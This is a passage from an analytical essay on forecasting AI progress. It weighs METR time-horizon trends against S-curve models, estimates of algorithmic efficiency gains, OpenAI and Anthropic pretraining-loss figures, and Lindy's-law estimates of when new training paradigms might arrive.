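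But the errors are not really comparable, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the single S-curve by minimising the same error the table reports. METR fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, and Ge and colleagues fitted the multiplied curves to the models' passes and failures on individual tasks. Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models most of the weight. A 10 percent error on a model with a two-hour time horizon is 12 minutes, three times GPT-4's entire time horizon. A curve can therefore have a lower error than the others because it fits the last few models closely.

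They also scored every curve on the same models they used to fit it. A curve with more adjustable numbers usually does better on such a test, whether or not it forecasts well. The two multiplied S-curves have six, while METR's exponential has two.

The evidence that base models had slowed is especially weak. The last model in the data without reasoning training is a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so the estimated inflection point for base models comes a month after the last direct evidence about them. After October 2024, the base component can only be estimated from models that combine it with reasoning.

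A newer test suggests that ability without reasoning kept improving. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers had earlier used data up to April 2026 to predict that such time horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028. The test uses different tasks from METR's, and Astra gets so many of them right that the estimate is rough. Training on reasoning may also improve a model's immediate answers, so the test doesn't cleanly measure the base component. Still, the result would be surprising if the base component had nearly stopped growing.

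The formula also leaves out computing power and money. It depends only on the date, so it can't be used to tell whether a method has stopped yielding gains or has become too expensive to scale. Ge and colleagues say that gains in base models slowed because further scaling became prohibitively expensive. If so, the method still worked, and companies could resume scaling it when they had more money or cheaper chips.

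Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI models well-defined tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with a program that scores each answer. It also pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR usually runs each AI model on each task six times, then fits a curve of this form:

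chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, meaning the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure because ordinary test scores stop at 100 percent and so cannot show whether growth is exponential.

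GPT-5's time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but it does not fail half the time at every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, so an employee who already knew the project would probably be faster.

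METR considered fitting an S-curve but decided against it because it saw no sign of a slowdown, and because small differences in data from the early part of a curve can produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust the ceiling that Ge and colleagues found, and also a reason not to treat METR's exponential as evidence that there is no ceiling.

### The forecast against later models

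The single S-curve failed almost immediately. It was supposed to reach half its ceiling in June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could not be much above four and a half hours. METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours in December 2025. Ge and colleagues published two months later, but their data stop in November and so omit this result. Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

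The two-component version took longer to test because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. A time horizon that started at GPT-5's and doubled every seven months would have reached about 6.7 hours by that date. Both components would have been past their inflection points, so each could at most double, which puts the ceiling below 27 hours. This limit is generous because the base component had passed its inflection point long before.

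By then METR was running out of hard enough tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. When METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

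METR added much longer tasks to its tests and published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

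The table compares that result with several ways of projecting forward from GPT-5:

| Projection | Time horizon in November 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Below 4.6 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 10.5 |
| Doubling every 135 days | 26 |
| Two S-curves multiplied | Below 27 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 44 |
| Reported for recent models | About 40 |

Only the 3.6-month projection comes close, and METR estimated that rate partly from the models it is supposed to predict. The 135-day rate was known in August 2025 and was still too slow. Cotra, who works at METR and expected exponential growth, guessed in January 2026 that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours. So Ge and colleagues underestimated progress, as did people who disagreed with them, though by more. The comparison is approximate because the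 new tasks differ from the old ones.

Their forecast was conditional on no new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. A defender of the forecast could say that one arrived in 2026, but outsiders can't easily check this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of research inside Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up, with wide uncertainty, to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns.

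Faster research might mean that existing methods are being refined more quickly or that a new paradigm has already appeared. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot show which is true, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors.

Without an agreed definition of a breakthrough, the product model is almost impossible to refute, because continued growth can always be attributed to another breakthrough and stalled growth to the lack of one. The chip roadmap had the same weakness in reverse, since anyone could rescue or refute a predicted limit by deciding whether a workaround counted as overcoming it. Ge and colleagues could have made a much stronger test by naming in advance the changes in training that would qualify as a new component.

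### How far to trust the measurements

A trend in time horizons is informative only if tasks get consistently harder for AI as they get longer. In October 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

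The paper replaces METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. When the researchers split METR's tasks into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four, the curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The largest changes were for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Ge and colleagues use models from that era to estimate how base models progressed, so their date for the base inflection point may partly reflect a quirk in the tasks.

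The same paper does not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. It also calculates a general ability score for each AI model without converting difficulty into human time, and after rescaling, these scores match METR's published trend almost perfectly. The growth is probably real in some sense, even if "hours" is a slightly misleading name for what is measured. The paper is more doubtful about future growth, because METR's older tasks took up to 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate in longer ones.

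Measurements of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. METR lacks usable timings for 29 percent of the older tasks and uses an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The time horizons were much less stable. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent.

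This is fairly reassuring, because the doubling time matters more than the level for the question of paradigms. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic problem that AI capability has no natural unit. A degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody knows whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is the same amount of improvement as going from two-hour tasks to four-hour tasks. So whether progress looks exponential or seems to be stalling can depend on the scale of the chart.

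An S-curve plotted in hours has an inflection point, but the same curve has none on the logarithmic scale that METR uses, because its slope there is proportional to 1 − σ, which falls from the start. When AI progress will reach its inflection point therefore depends partly on the choice of axis. It is safer to ask how long the last doubling took, although the answer still depends on using human time as the measure.

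Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. He compared projections based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant gap would not change the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persists, it would mean that the fastest growth is confined to tidy, automatically scored tasks like those METR used for its chart.

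That would matter to many people because forecasters rely heavily on the chart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, responded to Ge and colleagues in May 2026. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that it need not start flattening just when someone decides to analyse it.

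He compares their paper to two well-known series of failed forecasts. The United Nations kept predicting that birth rates would soon level off in countries where they were falling steadily. Official forecasters of solar power expected each year's growth in new installations to be the last. The next AI model released after Ge and colleagues finished their analysis was far above their curve.

Alexander's examples show that people commonly predict flattening too early. But he picked them to illustrate that mistake, so they don't show that it is more common than expecting a trend to continue for too long. Chip forecasters made both mistakes, predicting the end of optical lithography too early and expecting clock speeds to keep rising for too long.

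Alexander argues, more usefully, that anyone who claims to understand why AI progress will slow should have an explicit model, with figures for data centre construction and for how quickly training becomes more efficient. Those who treat AI progress as a black box should instead start from a neutral default, for which he suggests Lindy's law. Ge and colleagues fall between these two approaches. They give an explicit formula and a plausible account of reasoning, but they get their dates by fitting curves to time horizons, and the formula includes none of the inputs Alexander asks for.

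Alexander and Ge agree on more than the tone of Alexander's essay suggests. Both think new methods have probably helped to sustain METR's trend, but they disagree about whether to expect more of them by default. Alexander writes that researchers keep inventing "new paradigms of data generation" to get past shortages of training data, and asks how long they can continue. Ge and colleagues say that extrapolating the trend means betting on further breakthroughs, which they think is reasonable because breakthroughs have been common over the past decade.

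### Whether one method can carry the trend

It is also possible that AI progress needs no new paradigms for some time, because the existing ones have not saturated. Suppose that the time horizon H depends on the computing power C used in training as follows:

H = A × C^a

A and a are constants. If companies increase C by a fixed percentage every year, H also grows by a fixed percentage every year, so a single method produces exponential growth without an S-curve. In the product model, each component has a ceiling because Ge and colleagues chose a curve with one, and there are too few data to show that these ceilings exist.

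If a is 1, a doubling every seven months requires 3.3 times as much computing power each year. A doubling every 3.6 months requires ten times as much each year, or a thousand times as much after three years. No company can pay for that for long, so either a has to be well above 1 or most of the growth has to come from using computing power better. Alexander reports that forecasters who study the inputs in detail expect that companies can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years, mainly by building data centres. On that view, companies will need a new paradigm only when money or electricity runs short.

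Experience with reinforcement learning fits this picture fairly well, without proving it. Before GPT-5's release, ryan_greenblatt took seriously the argument that scaling up reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress in 2025, with time horizons of about eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Developers had enormously increased their use of this new paradigm, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. One explanation, which Ge and colleagues favor, is that reasoning made up for a slowdown in base models. Another is that progress depends mostly on total investment, and developers put their money into whichever method currently gives the best returns.

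Cotra suggests that time horizons could lengthen dramatically without any new training method. A one-hour task, such as fixing one bug, is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project can usually be divided, and one that takes years nearly always can. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, a model that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to handle a project of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. She doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task. Still, a very long time horizon could come from organising existing models better, and METR's measure may stop being meaningful at about the point where the debate becomes most important.

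The case for a new paradigm is stronger for work that nobody can score automatically. Reinforcement learning on reasoning requires automatic checks. Mathematics and programming have them, and models have improved most in these areas. But when a researcher chooses a direction that seems promising, it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

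These results do not prove that existing methods will fail at judgement. Models' judgement may improve in the same way, only later, and skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to tasks that are harder to check. But if those skills don't carry over, the present paradigms could sustain METR's original trend for years while progress on open-ended research stalls until there is a method that can learn without a quick, reliable check.

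## How much measured AI progress came from paradigm changes

Whether AI will need new paradigms depends partly on where its past gains came from. If most came from a few large changes, a forecaster has to guess when the next one will arrive, whereas if they came from thousands of small improvements, the average rate of improvement may be enough to make a forecast. Time horizons measure only how capable each model is, so they can't show what produced the gains. Researchers who want to separate the sources usually start with algorithmic progress, the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance.

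### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Suppose a developer trains several models by one method, each with a different amount of computing power, and plots their performance against computing power. A better method shifts the curve to the left because each level of performance takes less computing power, as explained in *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends. The size of the shift is called the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method takes 10^22 arithmetic operations to reach some level and the new one takes 10^21, the gain is tenfold.

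In an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computing power by 2019.

Comparing an old training method directly with a new one is expensive because someone has to train models with both. Researchers therefore usually take the total increase in capability, subtract what the extra computing power would explain, and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. The remainder combines the effects of new paradigms, cleaner training text and corrected mistakes with any error in the estimates of computing power.

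### Joining 38 benchmarks into one scale

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, soon become too easy for the best models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 of them into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models and tests connect them. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to zero.

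GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The steady growth isn't built into the formula, which contains no dates.

To separate algorithms from computing power, Ho and colleagues used a second formula:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much capability rises with computing power, and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each family differ in size but share a training method. The average was 0.168. Using that value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the computing power needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of:

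exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

On these figures, better methods account for slightly more than half of the 0.55 units a year, and greater computing power accounts for the rest. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain because a small change in k changes it a lot. The estimated yearly gain is fivefold using the first Llama family, fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. Including statistical error, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold.

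The estimate also averages over the arrival of reasoning models, which by one measure had a large but not overwhelming effect. In a separate analysis, Ho and Berg estimated that the shift to reasoning was worth about as much as ten times more computing power in pretraining. In the formula above, that is 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units, equal to about eight months of progress at the overall trend.

### A forecast from September 2024

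Ho and colleagues tested their trend as a forecast by extending it from the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and comparing it with models released over the next year. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that set a new record after the cut-off was a reasoning model. The researchers deliberately chose close to the worst possible date for the test, so the small miss is fairly encouraging for trend extrapolation.

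The same forecasting error can look small on one scale and large on another. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend's growth rate to change once, they found a rate of 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. A forecast that kept the old rate would be 0.34 units too low after a year. But capability on this scale rises with the logarithm of the time horizon, and by their conversion formula an increase of 0.34 units corresponds to a time horizon about 3.5 times as long.

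The estimated bend came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, but it may be misdated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves on four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit for those three used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and growth two to three times as fast for reasoning models. A fitted line that can bend but not jump will tend to bend early to meet the higher points.

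Ho and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data. It usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38 percent of cases with no acceleration. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 40 percent of its alarms would be real. In the real data, the growth rate rose by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just short of the doubling they required for an alarm.

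### Two large changes in pretraining

An analysis led by Ho estimated that language-model pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They replaced individual components of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most replacements less than doubled the computing power needed. All the changes together made the model 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains, so the improvements partly overlapped.

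The researchers found most of the missing progress by varying the size of the models. Before 2017, the standard language model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, introduced that year, compares the words in a passage with one another directly. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the lower of two performance levels and 29 times as efficient at the higher one.

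This happens whenever one method improves faster with scale. Suppose the LSTM's loss, or prediction error, falls towards its minimum in proportion to C^(−p), where C is computing power, and the Transformer's falls in proportion to C^(−q). Then the compute-equivalent gain from switching is:

gain = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

If q is larger than p, the gain keeps growing as developers use more computing power, even if nobody invents anything else.

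The other large change corrected a rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more training text. A team that included Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the rule in 2020. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers should use more text than the rule recommended. The efficiency developers lose by following the old rule grows with the scale of training.

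At the scale of 2023 models, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate these gains:

| Source | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Corrected balance of text and model size | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Combined | About 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000, and better data or untested inventions might explain the gap. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

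Measured progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the model processes each word. If the computing power used to train them grows at the historical rate, their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twofold relative to an ordinary Transformer. The 63 percent trend comes from growth in computing power, so extending it means forecasting bigger training runs.

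The figure of 352 is an extrapolation. The largest Transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the 2023 scale uses roughly 100,000 times the computing power at which Gundlach and colleagues measured the 29-fold gap. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs than Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. The two changes still account for most of the gain even if the difference between the exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller.

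Neither change was a new training paradigm. The Transformer gave developers a better network for the same task of predicting text, much as FinFETs gave chip makers a better transistor. The 2022 change fixed what *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls a mistake. So a few changes can account for most progress without being new paradigms.

### The case for many small changes

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, attributes efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. Evidence from older fields of computing supports this view. Katja Grace's 2013 review of chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas, cited by Hernandez and Brown, found that algorithms had contributed roughly between half as much as hardware and just as much. Most of the algorithmic gains came in small steps that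 looked smooth over several years. Grace warned that the estimates were probably optimistic, because people tend to measure areas that are improving quickly.

For language models, the best evidence of steady accumulation comes from training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of each year's published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better text raised efficiency 12-fold and better methods raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The text improved because people collected more of it and got better at extracting and filtering it, which looks more like gradual refinement than a breakthrough.

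Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of dates. Patel and Han start in 2019, after the Transformer had already replaced the LSTM, so they leave out the largest item on Gundlach and colleagues' list. Gundlach and colleagues stop in 2023 and run no experiments on training data. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists many techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including new ways to compress a model's memory of earlier text and to train the model to predict several words at once. This is a reasonable objection to applying their results to current models, but the list doesn't show how much computing power each technique saved.

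The most plausible history combines the two views, with small improvements accumulating throughout and a rare large one changing how much developers gain from scaling up. Large changes may be hard to spot early because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a method could look mediocre, or even worse than the existing one, until someone tries it at large scale.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements that separate pretraining from everything after it. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

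OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other training techniques only harness intelligence that comes from building a good predictor. He reported the loss of OpenAI's models on unseen samples from the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). An unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). If the losses use natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 40 percent, and the unreleased model gave it 48 percent.

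In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the released models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This is surprising because each tenfold increase in computing power usually reduces loss by less than the one before.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Over those years, OpenAI's models went from doing brief coding tasks to doing work that takes people hours. Pretraining therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

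Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve and compared loss with an index of general capability called AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

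These figures come close to a controlled experiment. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, has the best loss of the four but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Some of the gain may have come from other changes after pretraining, so 22 points is more of an upper limit on the reasoning paradigm's contribution.

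Ge and colleagues claimed that progress in base models had slowed, and the loss record supports this for OpenAI. But the slowdown ended about three months after the last model in their data, and Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) takes the new figures as evidence against a plateau. A forecaster who looked only at the flat years could easily have mistaken a pause at one company for the limit of a method.

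### What caused the 2026 acceleration?

The new figures are not clear evidence of a new training paradigm. The improvement is in pretraining, the oldest of the three paradigms, and reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss. OpenAI might have found a new kind of network or a much better source of text, either of which could be as important as the Transformer, but loss figures alone can't show whether it did.

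A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI released a backlog of improvements. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power it already had.

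Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the unreleased model in November 2026, loss fell by 0.178, or about 0.05 a year. That is roughly twice the rate Cotra and Denain found before the break and a third of the rate after it. If OpenAI made improvements steadily but used them late, the average rate is a better guide to its research progress than either of those two. A backlog can run out, so a forecast based on the faster, later rate would soon be too optimistic.

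AI-assisted research could have contributed too. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce insights about pretraining. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. But the break came in February, before this rise, so AI assistance is a better explanation for the later models than for the first drop. Pachocki says an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably happen as soon as 2027.

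The evidence from Anthropic is different because METR had inside access to the company, and it credited AI research assistance with most of Anthropic's faster progress. Outsiders have proposed other readings of the public data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's capability growth roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have received the same boost from large-scale reasoning training a year later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits METR's chart quite well.

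These explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI labour caused the speed-up, better models should speed research up further. If reasoning training made improvements easier to find, future progress depends on how many are left. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks both contributed. He argues that anyone who doubts the role of AI labour should conclude that research effort itself has become more productive, since something must explain the faster progress.

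### What outsiders can and can't measure

The loss figures could be misleading. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels.

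Estimates of computing power may be even less reliable. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But it covers only "most" models, and a reply to that post points out that the very largest could have used more.

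Overestimating computing power (F) makes algorithms (b) look worse than they are. In Ho and colleagues' formula, an estimate of F that is ten times too high lowers b by 0.39 units, more than a year of algorithmic progress at their rate. An error that stayed the same from year to year would cancel out of the growth rate, but if it grew as companies became more secretive, recent algorithmic progress has been faster than outsiders thought. Even a perfect estimate of F would not show whether the progress came from new paradigms, because Kaplan's "algorithmic progress" covers all paradigms.

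AI companies probably have much better measurements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they compare new methods with recent ones every few months, and he asks them to publish the results. Frequent comparisons avoid most of the distortion that Gundlach and colleagues found when they measured modern models against LSTMs. Testing base models of several sizes, each with and without a new kind of later training, would show fairly directly how much a paradigm adds.

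### What aggregate trends hide

Capability can grow smoothly while the source of that growth changes. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved mostly through training done after pretraining. In 2026, pretraining progress sped up sevenfold, but general capability did not speed up to match. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, the top score on its capability index rose by 6.2 points in the six months before February 2026 and by 6.3 in the following four months. That is about 1.5 times as fast, but each score is uncertain by around 3 points, so there may have been no acceleration.

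METR researchers suggest that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text before they answer. A capability index reflects this difference, but pretraining loss does not. Techkoll describes the explanation in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents it as a hypothesis, but it fits the comparison of GPT-4o and o3, and it would explain how a forecaster could miss a major transition by following either measure alone.

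In an industry-wide trend, one company's transition can also look like the whole industry's. The acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, which was then far enough ahead to set most of the records. If nostalgebraist is right, the frontier later accelerated again because Anthropic adopted the same paradigm, so someone estimating how often new paradigms arrive could count that paradigm twice.

Aggregate trends are still useful for short-term forecasts of overall capability, as the September 2024 test suggests, but much less useful for predicting new abilities. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table doesn't mention programming or mathematics, two of the areas where later models improved most. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.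 From 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, or a year and a half at the old one, but forecasters could not infer from either date which abilities to prepare for.

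## Estimating how often new paradigms arrive

Smooth trends in capability are little help in predicting when the next training paradigm will appear. A more direct approach is to list past paradigms with their dates and calculate how often they arrived, but such lists are short and people disagree about what belongs on them.

### Alexander's list and Lindy's law

In May 2026 Scott Alexander published such a list in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was replying to people who believe that large language models (LLMs) can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. They conclude that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument and asks how long a new paradigm would take. His landmarks are:

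- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: neural networks with several layers
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the Transformer and LLMs
- 2022: training on human feedback, and chatbots
- 2024: long written reasoning

He treats the list as a family tree and asks which ancestor today's LLMs would share with AGI. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not LLMs. If LeCun is right, AGI needs an advance about as large as the one in 2017. A more pessimistic sceptic might think it needs one as large as deep learning itself.

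Alexander estimates both waits with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) credits the rule to the American journalist Albert Goldman, who came up with it about 60 years ago as commentary on television.

One way to justify the rule is to suppose that a forecaster comes across a paradigm at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the paradigm is a years old, it will last at least another t years whenever that share is below a/(a + t), so:

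chance of lasting at least t more years = a / (a + t)

The Transformer was nine years old in 2026 and deep learning was 16, which gives these waits:

| Chance that a successor has arrived | Years until an advance as large as LLMs | Years until an advance as large as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 9 | 16 |
| 75% | 27 | 48 |
| 90% | 81 | 144 |

Alexander emphasises the first row, arguing that even someone who is sure AGI needs another advance as large as LLMs should give it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029, about when people who think LLMs are enough expect AGI. He is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean AGI is far away. But the last row is equally part of the forecast, and it gives a one in ten chance that the wait is longer than 81 years.

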